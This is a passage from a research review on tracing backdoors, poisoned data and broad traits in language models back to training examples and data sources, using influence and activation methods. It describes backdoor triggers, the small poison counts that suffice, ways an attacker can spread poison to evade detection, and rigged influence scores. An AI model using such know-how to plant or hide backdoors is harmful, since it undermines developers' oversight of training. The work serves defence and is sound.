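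Honest participants' scores dropped partly because the researchers rescaled all scores to add up to one, so a gain for one participant had to come from the others. In another combination, accuracy rose from 70.12% to 77.23%, so the attacker may have earned some of its extra credit. The result is still a problem for reputations based on rank. If a developer drops the lowest-ranked source after every run, an attacker that moves up can push an honest source into last place. A fixed standard, such as measured harm on a trusted set, avoids this problem.

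Group penalties can also lower the reputations of honest participants. FPP penalizes everyone who trained in a bad round because it doesn't inspect individual updates, which keeps participants' data private. Suppose the server picked six of 12 participants at random for each round. With one attacker, an honest participant would share 45% of its rounds with the attacker, which is below the 53% that the rule tolerates. With two attackers, it would share 73% of its rounds with at least one of them, so honest participants' reputations would fall too, at least until the attackers' reputations were so low that the server rarely picked them. A developer who blames every source in a bad training run would have the same problem.

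The person who calculates the scores may also be dishonest. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) describes a company that trains a model and pays vendors according to their influence scores, but secretly favors one of them. If the company made up the scores, an auditor who can submit test examples could detect the inconsistency. Instead, it trains a slightly different model for which calculating the scores correctly gives the results it wants.

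The researchers tested this with simple classifiers on three image data sets. For each data set, they picked 50 training images at random and tried to make each one the most influential in the set. They succeeded for 64% to 88% of the images while losing at most three percentage points of accuracy, and for up to 94% when they allowed larger losses. They also proved that the scores of some examples cannot be manipulated. An auditor could not detect the attack without access to the training process or its logs. This is a smaller concern for a developer that scores sources for its own use, but vendors and regulators should not assume that correctly calculated influence scores are neutral evidence.

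### Excluding, down-weighting or quarantining a source

A developer who distrusts a source can exclude it, but may then lose good data. Suppose an honest source would bring a benefit *b*, a malicious one would do harm *h*, and the probability that this source is malicious is *p*. Excluding it makes sense if

p h > (1 − p) b, or p > b/(b + h)

If a malicious source would do 99 times as much harm as an honest one would do good, a 1% chance of malice is enough to justify excluding it. If the harm and benefit are equal, the chance must be above 50%. So it makes sense to exclude a small website on weak evidence, but the same evidence may not justify losing the only large collection of text in some language.

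Some defenses routinely reject honest participants. One method that Bouchiha and Blanc tested keeps the 13 most typical of 20 updates, so it rejects seven even when nobody is attacking. It wrongly rejected about 7% of honest updates when six participants attacked from the start, and 26% when the attack began at round 60 of 100. The quota explains most of the increase, because every update rejected before the attack was honest, though Bouchiha and Blanc suggest that late attackers have more time to blend in. A developer who always cuts the worst tenth of sources would likewise reject good sources even when none are bad.

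Low quality may also be a weaker reason to exclude data than it seems. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. Small models did better with filtered data. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better with the unfiltered sample than with any filtered version if they trained for long enough. Adding documents with their words in random order even improved some of the larger models.

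This takes a lot of computing. The researchers project that the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens would overtake one popular filtered version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. Below that scale, filtering remains worthwhile. They also expect an exception for text that is false, not just low in quality. A model that often reads that Copenhagen is the capital of France will probably learn it. Poisoned data is similar, so the study supports leniency toward low-quality sources but not deceptive ones. A source's reputation should therefore record measured harm separately from low quality.

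A system can reduce a source's weight instead of excluding it entirely. FLARE gives a participant full weight if its reputation is above a threshold, partial weight if it is between half the threshold and the threshold, and no weight if it is lower. With 30% of participants sending noise, the system's accuracy on photographs was 85.1%. Removing partial weights lowered it to 76.7%, the largest drop from removing any single component.

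Those results may not carry over to backdoors in language models. If a source contains 1,000 poisoned documents and the developer uses a random quarter of its data, about 250 poisoned documents remain, which was enough for the gibberish backdoor. Down-weighting suits a source whose data is slightly bad throughout, because the harm shrinks with the weight, but it is a poor response to suspected poison that works above a fixed number of documents.

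Quarantine means keeping new data out of the main training run until the developer has tested it, for instance by training a small model with and without it. This delays good data, takes extra computing, and finds only the harm that the tests measure. But the delay also gives a website's owner time to notice and report a hack. FPP's practice of returning to the last approved model is a useful backup, although with a large language model it would mean repeating all the training since that point.

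Quarantine also lets a developer correct mistakes. An excluded source produces no new scores, so the developer can't learn from the record that excluding it was a mistake. A developer who keeps testing samples from distrusted sources outside the main run can restore an honest source's reputation without training the finished model on its data in the meantime.

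## Tracing a backdoor after its trigger is known

A developer can lower a source's reputation only for harm that somebody has linked to its data. Making that link is easiest when a user or tester already knows a backdoor's trigger and can reproduce the bad behavior. The developer then has to find the training examples that caused it. Finding an unknown trigger is a separate and harder problem.

### The procedure

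1. The developer collects prompts that trigger the backdoor, along with the model's bad answers, and sets some aside for the final test.
2. The developer chooses a behavior measure, such as the score the model gives the bad answer.
3. An attribution method ranks the training examples by their influence on that measure.
4. The developer removes the highest-ranked examples.
5. The developer retrains the model on the rest, with the same settings.
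6. Testers try the new model on the triggered prompts they set aside, and on ordinary prompts to check that it still works.

The ranking only produces suspects, and the last two steps test whether removing them gets rid of the backdoor.

If the trigger is a fixed phrase, searching the training data for it is much simpler than attribution. Attribution is worth the effort when the phrase also appears in innocent documents, when its wording varies, or when the trigger is something like a topic. Many experiments don't test these cases, because they use a fixed trigger that appears only in the poisoned examples.

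### A backdoor with harmless look-alikes

Li and colleagues built a harder test for their September 2026 paper. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 science questions. Each question had a heading that placed it in a "review" or "practice" set, and some also had a short note that served as the trigger. The backdoor made the model answer wrongly only when the note appeared on a review question. The training data consisted of:

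- 4,000 clean examples without the note, half of them review questions and half practice questions
- 500 poisoned examples, which were review questions with the note and a wrong answer
- 500 harmless examples, which were practice questions with the note and the correct answer

The exact wording of the headings and notes varied. A search for the note would find 1,000 examples, half of them harmless. Ranking those 1,000 examples first, in random order, would give an AUPRC of about 0.5, so an attribution method has to score above 0.5 to be more useful than a text search.

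The fine-tuned model gave the planted answer to 80.9% of review questions with the note. It answered 94.4% of review questions correctly without the note and 94.6% of practice questions correctly with it.

The team then ranked the training examples with four gradient-based methods. One of them, LESS, adjusts the training gradients for the optimizer and ignores their length when it compares them with the test gradient. These are the average AUPRCs over three training runs, where chance is about 0.1:

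| Method | Loss on the whole response | Loss on the explanation | Raw score (logit) of the answer | Answer's lead over the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.221 | 0.180 |
| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.104 | 0.872 | 0.782 |
| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| LESS | 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.183 | 0.207 |

The behavior measure mattered so much because the poisoning changed only the final answer in each response and left the ordinary explanation intact. The loss on the whole response averages over every token, so the explanation outweighs the single answer token. The loss on the explanation excludes that token.

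TracIn's advantage over gradient similarity may come from its use of checkpoints saved before the model had learned the poisoned answers, when the gradients for those answers were still large. The experiment did not separate this cause from other possible ones.

TracIn with the answer's logit also placed, on average, fewer than one of the 500 harmless look-alikes among its top 500 examples. Activation similarity placed about 106 of them in its top 500, twice as many as random selection would, so it was partly detecting the note rather than the harm.

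TracIn did almost as well on Gemma-2-9B, with an AUPRC of 0.855, but reached only 0.464 on Llama-3.1-8B, where the backdoor was weaker, with an attack success rate of 49.0%. The four gradient methods' best scores on Llama ranged from 0.41 to 0.46. Activation similarity averaged 0.626, though its results varied widely between runs. TracIn's large lead on Qwen3-8B therefore does not hold for every model.

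### Retraining without the suspects

For each ranking, the team removed the top 500 examples and retrained Qwen3-8B:

| Examples removed | Share of the poison removed | Attack success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 10.5% | 80.9% |
| Top 500 from TRAK, answer's logit | 19.5% | 81.1% |
| Top 500 from TracIn, loss on the whole response | 50.3% | 56.3% |
| Top 500 from TracIn, answer's lead | 74.7% | 5.1% |
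| Top 500 from TracIn, answer's logit | 84.3% | 5.3% |
| All 500 poisoned examples | 100% | 5.0% |

The remaining 5% is close to the model's ordinary error rate, so the backdoor was probably gone. Accuracy on clean questions barely changed.

TracIn with the answer's lead missed about 126 poisoned examples, but removing the ones it found was still enough to eliminate the backdoor. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that a backdoor can need a minimum number of poisoned examples. The developer doesn't have to find all the poison to fix the current model. But missed examples stay in the data, where they could combine with new poison in the next training run, and they don't count against their source.

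Removing about half of the poison gave unpredictable results, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points between runs. Attack success can also drop when a method removes little of the poison. LESS, with the loss computed on the whole response, removed only 11.3% of the poison, hardly more than random selection, yet the attack success rate afterward averaged 62.0%, with a standard deviation of 29 points. A developer should therefore retrain several times and compare the results with those from removing the same number of examples at random.

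The experiment was also easier than it would be in practice, because the team removed exactly as many examples as had been poisoned. A real developer would not know that number, but could remove examples in stages until the attack success rate falls to the model's ordinary error rate.

### Which output to start from

Li and colleagues also varied the example whose behavior they traced. TracIn's AUPRC with the answer's logit was 0.872 when the prompt contained the trigger and the answer was the planted one. It was 0.061 for the correct answer after a triggered prompt, and 0.308 for the planted answer after an untriggered prompt. So the developer needs an example with both the trigger and the planted answer, and a better attribution method or behavior measure cannot substitute for one.

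Sometimes a single example is enough. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Delta-Influence*, traced attacks on image classifiers from one misclassified test image. Their data sets contained 50,000 training images, of which 0.25% to 1% were poisoned. They found that ordinary influence scores often failed to pick out the poison, so they looked at how the scores changed:

1. Calculate each training image's influence on the misclassified test image, using EK-FAC.
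2. Alter the test image, for instance by blurring or rotating it, and give it a random label.
3. Calculate the influence scores again.
4. Repeat this with several alterations, and flag the training images whose scores drop sharply nearly every time.

The alterations break the connection between the poisoned images and the wrong prediction, so those images consistently lose influence. Clean images may lose influence under one alteration but rarely do so under all of them.

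In tests of three kinds of attack on each of two data sets, Delta-Influence succeeded in all six cases, while EK-FAC by itself succeeded in three. A case counted as a success if fewer than 5% of attack attempts worked after retraining.

Whether the developer starts from a bad output or a known piece of poison can affect how well tracing works. One of the attacks uses subtly altered training images with correct labels to make the model misclassify a particular test image. On the classification task with ten categories, tracing from that test image removed the attack. Tracing from a known poisoned training image found less than half as much of the poison and left the attack fully working. With 100 categories, both starting points worked. A developer who finds a poisoned document should therefore also look for an output that it affected.

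Delta-Influence raises fewer false alarms when it starts from more examples of the bad behavior. In a separate test with 10% poison and a visible patch as the trigger, 49.0% of the images it flagged were poisoned when it started from one test image, compared with 66.7% for five images and only slightly more, 67.2%, for ten.

### Removing too much or too little

Delta-Influence fixed the models despite many false alarms. In one case, it flagged all 125 poisoned images, but these were only 2.9% of the images it flagged, so it flagged about 4,300 in total, or 9% of the training set. Removing that many did little harm to the classifier's accuracy. False alarms would do more harm to the reputations of data sources, because nearly everyone the developer blamed would be innocent.

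The share of poison a method finds is also a poor guide to whether it will stop the attack. In the attack with correctly labeled images, Delta-Influence found 19.4% of the poison on the ten-category data set. Removing the flagged images reduced the attack's success to zero, while removing the other 80.6% of the poison left it at 100%. A few of the poisoned images may have done nearly all the damage, although the flagged set also contained about 2,800 clean images, which could also have contributed. In the team's attack with a faint pattern across the whole image, by contrast, almost all the poison had to be removed.

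Instead of retraining, a developer can try to remove the influence of the flagged examples from the existing model, which is called unlearning. In the Delta-Influence experiments, continuing to train on the remaining data worked about as well as retraining from scratch. Methods that push the model away from the flagged images also stopped the attacks, but they reduced accuracy because many of those images were clean.

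Pushing a model away from suspect data works better when that data is identified accurately. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) apply this method to models that summarize text. Their poisoned data trains the model to write summaries with, for example, reversed sentiment or false facts. It has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor. They calculate each example's influence on 1,000 clean documents, use other software to check the top 20% for signs of tampering, and then adjust the model to raise its loss on the examples that fail.

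With 10% of the training data poisoned, this removed the bad behavior in 85.3% of cases on average and barely reduced summary quality. Retraining without the poisoned data removed it in every case and took 18 minutes, compared with 14 for unlearning, so unlearning saved little time on average. It would save more with larger models, which take hours to retrain.

For one model and sentiment attack, 86% of the poison was in the top 20%. The paper reports a recall of 93% after the content check, which cannot be a share of all the poison because the check covers only the top 20%. If it is a share of the poison in that group, the two steps together found about 80% of all the poison. When the attacker spread poisoned examples evenly across high, medium and low influence, average recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%.

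### Tracing with activations or losses

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, avoid parameter gradients. Their method, representation gradient tracing or RepT, describes each example by two things taken from one layer of the model. The first is the activation at the last token of the prompt, H, which summarizes the request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the response, g, which shows how the activation would have to change to make that response more likely. The influence score is the cosine similarity of the combined lists:

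score(z, q) = cos([H(z), g(z)], [H(q), g(q)])

The team fine-tuned three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,000 instructions. In 5% of the instructions, a fixed two-letter prefix triggered a response with a different sentiment. RepT's AUPRC rounded to 1.000 for all three models, while the gradient-based methods scored between 0.04 and 0.11, which is close to chance.

This gap is impressive, but a search for the prefix would also have found every poisoned example. The main backdoor comparison included no harmless examples with the same prefix, and RepT compares prompts as well as responses, so the prefix may have improved its ranking of the data. A later experiment on wrong science answers, by largely the same team, provides some evidence that RepT would do more than recognize a trigger. Activation similarity alone had an AUPRC of 0.100. Adding information about both the training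 response and the traced behavior raised it to 0.984, while adding either one alone did not help.

RepT can also show which words in a training example influenced the model's answer. After a model was taught that the chemical symbol for silver is Na, RepT highlighted "Na" in the training examples behind a wrong answer. A developer could use this to correct a document instead of deleting it.

RepT needs access to the model's activations, which companies that sell closed models usually do not provide. Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, need only the model's losses. They train K slightly different versions of the model, each on a random sample of the training data. Then they calculate how the loss on a training example *z* and the loss on the bad output *q* vary together:

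I(z, q) = 1/(K − 1) × Σ_k [L_k(z) − L̄(z)] [L_k(q) − L̄(q)]

Here L_k is the loss of version *k*, and L̄ is its average over all versions. The score is high if the versions that predict *z* well also tend to produce *q*. For small changes to the model, this covariance is approximately proportional to the usual influence function, but it doesn't require calculating a gradient or a Hessian. In practice the team used the correlation, which gives less weight to examples with unusually large effects.

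They tried this on GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They made 50 versions of each model using 5,000 exam questions, 500 of which contained a trigger word and were answered with a refusal. When they traced a triggered refusal, the most influential examples consistently included poisoned ones. But this result comes from a few sample queries, without an AUPRC or a retraining test, and searching for the trigger word would again have found the poisoned examples. They traced only the fine-tuning data they had uploaded, not the data OpenAI used to build the models.

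### Why one method's results differ between studies

TracIn was good at finding the poisoned data in the science-question experiment but did no better than chance in the RepT comparison. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

One difference is how behavior was measured. TracIn's AUPRC was 0.872 when it used the answer's logit, but the RepT comparison used the ordinary loss. A developer can choose a single answer token for a multiple-choice question, but a change in the sentiment of a free-form response is spread over many words.

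Response length can also distort the rankings. The RepT paper found that short responses tend to have larger gradients, because a response's gradient is an average over its tokens. Methods that multiply gradients without correcting for their size can therefore rank short, harmless responses above the poison. Correcting for size helped in some of the paper's tests but not in the backdoor test. LESS, which makes this correction, had an AUPRC of 0.59 to 0.73 for finding harmful instructions and 0.05 to 0.11 for the backdoor.

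The results also depend on the kind of poison. In the same study, TracIn scored 0.54 to 0.74 when the poison consisted of false facts about silver or Canada. A false fact appears in both the training example and the bad answer, which makes the two easier to match. DataInf, a fast version of the influence function, was near chance on the backdoor, but in Thota and Nilizadeh's work it put most of the poison in the top 20%. Their poison affected ordinary summaries, so clean documents were suitable test examples.

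The scores are also not quite comparable, because chance-level AUPRC is 0.05 when 5% of the data is poisoned and 0.10 when 10% is, and the RepT comparison calculated AUPRC from only the top of each ranking. Before relying on a method, a developer should therefore test it by planting poison in their own data that produces the kind of behavior they want to trace.

### From poisoned examples to poisoned sources

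These experiments ranked individual examples and did not group them by source. The fine-tuning results are still fairly close to a real situation. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

Suppose one contractor had supplied the 500 poisoned science questions and another had supplied the 500 harmless ones with the same note. About 422 of TracIn's top 500 examples would come from the first contractor and almost none from the second, compared with 50 from each if the scores were unrelated to the source. With activation similarity, about 106 of the top 500 would come from the second contractor, twice the expected number, and its reputation might suffer because it used the same phrase as an attacker.

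Backdoors from pretraining can work at much lower poisoning rates than these experiments tested. Most used 5% to 10% poison, and even the lowest rate, 0.25%, is over a thousand times the 0.00016% of training tokens that was enough for the gibberish backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites other work in which backdoors planted by poisoning 0.01% to 0.1% of pretraining data survived later training.

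When few documents are poisoned, false alarms are the main problem. TracIn's top 500 contained 84.3% of the poison and about 1.9% of the clean examples without the note. If those rates held for ten million documents with 250 poisoned ones, the developer would flag about 211 of the poisoned documents and about 194,000 clean ones, more than 900 for each poisoned document. A stricter threshold would help, but the experiment does not show by how much.

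Grouping documents by source could make such a ranking useful. A clean website with 10,000 documents would have about 194 flagged. If all the poison came from one site of that size, that site would have about 400 flagged, which is 15 standard deviations more if the flags are independent. An attacker could avoid detection by spreading the poison over many sites.

The backdoor may also be missing from the model the developer examines. In a single run, Hu and colleagues pretrained a 4-billion-parameter model on a 100-billion-token corpus, 0.1% of which they had poisoned, with a rare string as the trigger. After pretraining, the model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on only 0.2% of triggered prompts. That rose to 22.5% after fine-tuning on clean demonstrations and was still 20.0% at the end of post-training. One possible reason is that the model had to learn to act as an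 agent before it could use what the poison had taught it.

A developer who tested only the pretrained model would have found almost no bad behavior to trace. Testing the finished model would have produced examples of it, but the developer would then have had to trace them back through all of post-training to documents from an earlier stage. Deng and colleagues found that scores like TracIn's are least reliable for documents the model saw that early.

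## Tracing changes in behavior that are spread across the data

A developer tracing a backdoor with a known trigger looks for a limited set of poisoned documents. Toxicity, bias and over-compliance may be harder to trace, because a model could pick them up from a huge number of documents that each have a small effect. Suppose every document in a training set made the model more toxic by the same amount. Removing the top tenth of documents in any ranking would then reduce toxicity no more than removing a random tenth. Every source would have the same mean score, and its total score would depend only on its size, so the developer would have no reason to blame one source more than another.

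Some broad traits do come mainly from identifiable data, while others seem to come from almost anything the model trains on.

### Toxic tokens in ordinary documents

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first tried removing the documents that most increased the probability of toxic sentences. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text, used EK-FAC to find these documents, and retrained the model without them. Removing up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%.

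Many of the top documents ranked highly because of punctuation and common words that had nothing to do with toxicity. A single score per document also hides a short toxic passage in a long, harmless text. The team therefore changed the method in three ways:

- They subtracted each document's influence on harmless sentences from its influence on toxic ones.
- They scored every token separately, which is possible because a document's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients.
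- They selected at most 2% of all tokens, starting with documents that had many high-scoring tokens, and included the tokens next to them.

Instead of deleting the selected tokens, they trained the model to make them less likely:

L = −Σ_{j∉T} log p_j + λ Σ_{j∈T} log p_j

Here T is the set of selected tokens, p_j is the probability the model gives token *j*, and λ, set to 1, is the strength of the penalty. The first term is the ordinary loss on the other tokens. The second raises the loss when the model predicts a selected token well.

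To measure toxicity, the team generated 25 completions for each prompt and counted the prompts with at least one toxic completion. These are the results for a model with a billion parameters:

| Training | Prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.1% | 18.74 |
| Documents with banned words removed | 44.8% | 18.48 |
| Documents flagged by a toxicity classifier removed | 35.7% | 18.58 |
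| Selected tokens suppressed | 6.5% | 22.22 |

The higher perplexity is a drawback, but the team largely avoided it by applying the method while fine-tuning an already trained model. Perplexity then rose by at most 0.5%, and toxicity still fell several-fold.

The comparison is weaker evidence that influence functions found the cause of the toxicity. The filters only kept toxic text out of the training data, whereas IF-Guide trained the model against it, so the penalty may explain much of the difference. The same classifier chose the toxic example sentences and judged the results. When the team used a different classifier, which looks for subtler toxicity such as stereotyping, the share of prompts fell from 56.3% to 23.0%, a smaller but still large improvement.

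A developer could turn these token scores into a source score by counting the selected tokens in each source. This might reveal a forum where many posts each contain a few toxic words, which document scores could miss. Coalson and colleagues did not test this method.

### Misaligned advice and unsafe answers

Harmful behavior is easier to trace when it comes from a distinct part of the data. Kowal and colleagues used data sets that were half harmful, and found that training on only the highest-scoring 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more "evil" than training on the full mixture. With insecure code, the model's evil score was near 1 out of 100 after training on the full mixture and about ten times higher after training on the selected examples. Some examples in the harmful half did far more damage than others.

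The low-compute, activation-based scores were less reliable when the bad data didn't resemble the behavior the scores were meant to explain. When the harmful examples were wrong solutions to math problems, the Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to identify them.

Kowal and colleagues also tried their methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the Vector Filter ranked safest also raised the instruction-following score to 67, but raised the evil score only to 0.8. Evil scores generally rose with the amount of training data, so some of the difference in evil scores may come from using less data.

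In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) looked for much rarer examples. In one test, they added 97 unsafe conversations and 127 safe responses to unsafe requests to 41,573 ordinary conversations. Tracing a long unsafe answer worked poorly because most of its words were harmless. Their method, DABUF, therefore starts from unsafe training examples. A classifier picks fewer than 200 suspected examples, people check them, and DABUF uses gradient similarity to find others like the confirmed ones.

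In a second test with different unsafe data, DABUF's top 100 examples included 57 unsafe ones, as did the top 100 from Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify unsafe text. But Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses to only 5% of the test prompts when retrained without DABUF's top 100, compared with 50% when retrained without Llama Guard's, the same rate as with no filtering. DABUF may have found the examples that most affected the model. However, the test used only 20 prompts, and in the backdoor experiment of Li and colleagues, removing about half of the poison gave very different results from one training run to the next. In the first test, DABUF reduced unsafe responses only from 93.3% to 86.7%, or by two prompts out of 30.

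Pan and colleagues then added 150 gender-biased examples to 10,000 biographies that a model used to predict people's occupations. They measured how much more often the model recognized male physicians than female ones. Removing the 100 examples that DABUF ranked highest reduced this gap from 0.08 to 0.02 for Gemma-2-9B, which matched the gap without the biased data, but only from 0.16 to 0.14 for Llama-3-8B. Removing the examples that a general text-similarity tool picked increased Llama's gap to 0.28, so filtering with a poor ranking can make bias worse. The researchers planted the bad examples themselves in both experiments, so the results don't show whether DABUF could trace bias that is spread through ordinary text.

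### Over-compliance in real preference data

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, examines a behavior that nobody had planted. It appeared in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open language model. After fine-tuning, the model refused certain harmful requests. After further training on preferences between answers, it still refused those requests on their own but often complied when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The instruction therefore worked like an accidental trigger.

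The preference data contained 378,000 pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Twenty language models wrote the answers, and GPT-4o graded them. The answer with the highest grade became the preferred one, and the developers picked the rejected one at random from the rest.

Goodfire's researchers took 150 prompts on which the model had begun to comply and averaged the difference in activations between the new answers and the old refusals. They then ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected answers matched this direction. In the top pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or sexually explicit request and the rejected answer refused. The researchers changed the data in three ways and repeated the preference training:

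| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in the top 30,000 pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with an answer from four of the 20 models | 84% |

Rankings by a language model judge and by LESS produced smaller reductions than the activation method with 30,000 pairs, but larger ones at the smallest number of removals. Swapping the answers slightly reduced the model's math score.

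The last row is a rare test of attributing a natural behavior to whole sources. For each of the 20 models, the researchers calculated what share of its preferred answers was in the top 3,000 pairs, then excluded the four models with the highest shares. The result is encouraging, but they tried four rankings, each of which picked a different set of four models, and the 84% comes from the most effective set. Excluding four models also discards much more data than removing the top 30,000 pairs, which are 8% of the total. If all 20 models appeared equally often, about 37% of the pairs would include an answer from at least one of the four.

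The models that wrote the answers may not be to blame, either. Swapping worked better than deleting, which suggests that many pairs contained a good refusal that GPT-4o had graded too low. Lowering the reputation of the model that wrote the other answer would not fix the grading. Provenance for preference data should therefore record who chose between the answers as well as who wrote them. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that when a single training score combines many goals, developers have little idea what their data teaches.

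Other preference data has had similar side effects. Goodfire's *predictive data debugging* reports that two public preference data sets improved models' general performance but made them less robust to some harmful requests. Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that safety-related values in a version of OLMo 3 became stronger during fine-tuning and weaker during preference training. They could predict the changes in values during preference training from the data alone, with a rank correlation of 0.741. A developer could use such predictions to screen a supplier's preference data before training on it.

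Commercial developers have also traced behavior to whole data sets. *Where do LLM values come from* cites a 2025 case in which Anthropic found that certain data sets caused its Claude model to hallucinate information from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI.

### Traits that remained after filtering

Rosser and Lee expected similar success with OLMo 3. They took a 7-billion-parameter version that had finished mid-training and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the developers' fine-tuning data. They then studied seven behaviors of the resulting model:

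- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- mentioning ethical frameworks
- leaning politically liberal
- favoring the positions of the Chinese Communist Party
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests

They ranked the documents for each behavior with EK-FAC, activation-based methods and a language model judge, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For most behaviors, this did no better than removing the same number of documents at random. Only refusal clearly responded to filtering.

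The result for validating feelings is especially surprising. Only about 0.2% of the documents combined the word "valid" with words such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 50 times that many documents, chosen for their influence on this behavior, did not reduce it.

One method did seem to remove the mentions of ethical frameworks. But on every other behavior, the retrained model also scored like a model that hadn't been fine-tuned, so the training run had probably gone badly. A developer should check that a retrained model still works before concluding that the removed data caused a behavior.

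Rosser and Lee next trained the model on only coding problems, and separately on only reasoning and science problems. Both versions still leaned liberal and presented both sides. Bold type and validating feelings were less common, and refusal did not increase. When they added the documents ranked highest for refusal to the coding data, refusals returned.

If coding data and reasoning data can each produce the liberal lean, removing either one may have no effect, as when two sources contain the same poisoned data. Shapley values would assign each source a share of the blame, but they wouldn't help the developer decide what to exclude, because almost any replacement could have the same effect. Refusal, in contrast, depends on particular documents, so a developer could reasonably trace it to whoever supplied them.

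### Learned in fine-tuning or already there

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach these behaviors through faint signals in nearly all of the documents. Or the model may have already learned them as part of an assistant persona, which fine-tuning only brought out. In that case, even coding problems might be enough to bring it out, because they also show an assistant answering a user.

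The researchers favor the second explanation for OLMo 3, whose mid-training data already included instructions and worked reasoning much like the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, the model gave usable assistant-like answers only 14.5% of the time. When they compared only usable answers, the difference between this model and the fine-tuned one disappeared for some behaviors but remained for bold type, validating feelings and refusal.

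The researchers also fine-tuned a version that had not gone through mid-training. Filtering then worked somewhat better, particularly for validating feelings, as expected if the second explanation is right. But that explanation can't fully account for the results, because the model seems to have learned to validate feelings at least partly during fine-tuning, and filtering the mid-trained version's data still failed to remove this behavior.

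In the comments on the post, a member of the *Phantom Transfer* team proposed combining the two explanations. Subtle features scattered throughout the text might bring out a persona along with its other preferences. A filter that looks for those preferences would miss the features. One of the post's authors thought this explanation was reasonable for OLMo 3 but suspected that *Phantom Transfer* worked through slight differences in meaning, which a real expert on the favored subject might notice.

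Another commenter questioned the experiment on bold type. Rosser and Lee had deleted the bold marks from training documents without reducing how many of the model's answers used bold. In the commenter's quick replication, deleting the marks from the right documents did reduce the use of bold. The commenter also found bold type in 69% of the original model's answers instead of the reported 29%, but warned that their setup might be flawed.

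The experiment's small scale is another reason for caution. Only 49% of the fine-tuned model's answers were usable as assistant answers, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3 model. So full-scale fine-tuning might teach more of these behaviors, and filtering might have a different effect.

If a model learned a behavior before fine-tuning, penalizing the suppliers of the fine-tuning data would be unfair and wouldn't solve the problem. The developer should measure the behavior before and after each stage of training, and blame a stage's sources only for the change during that stage. This comparison works only if the earlier model is able to show the behavior. For example, a model that rarely answers questions will rarely validate anyone's feelings, even if it has learned to.

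### Influential examples that did not cause the behavior

When removing top-ranked examples has no effect, the ranking may still contain useful information. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether models decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples for each of four open models. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction.

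They then kept the same questions but replaced each answer with a statement that the question could not be answered. This made the models much more likely to decline unanswerable questions, and it had a larger effect than rewriting randomly chosen examples. Substituting answers that encouraged the model to answer anyway had the opposite effect. The influence functions had found questions where a different answer would change the model's behavior.

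This is useful for repairing data, since a developer might correct a few answers instead of discarding a source. It is poor evidence for blaming a supplier, because the experiment changed the answers in the examples. A supplier's reputation should not suffer because its documents would have been harmful with different answers.

### Attribution compared with reading the documents

A developer can also have a language model read each document and judge whether it is harmful, without considering its effect on training. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, compared classifiers of this kind with attribution methods. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations, then ran a harder version in which the data also included safe responses to similar requests. These are some of the average AUPRCs:

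| Method | Without similar safe examples | With similar safe examples |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.269 | 0.253 |
| Activation similarity, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| EK-FAC, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.609 | 0.334 |

Activation similarity was nearly perfect in the easier version, but in the harder one, all the attribution methods often misidentified refusals as unsafe answers because the two looked alike. A vendor of safety training data could therefore get a bad reputation for supplying the examples that teach a model to refuse. The two best classifiers rarely made this mistake.

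Attribution did better at tracing facts. The team replaced names in the training data to create consistent false facts, which made simple word matching less useful. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient similarity ranked 58.4% of the relevant examples in its top 50, compared with 55.2% for activation similarity and 23.6% for word matching. With the 8-billion-parameter model, gradient and activation similarity both reached about 63%.

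For choosing pretraining data, a small classifier that rated documents' educational value produced slightly better models than gradient similarity did, using about a tenth of the compute. No method was best at every task.

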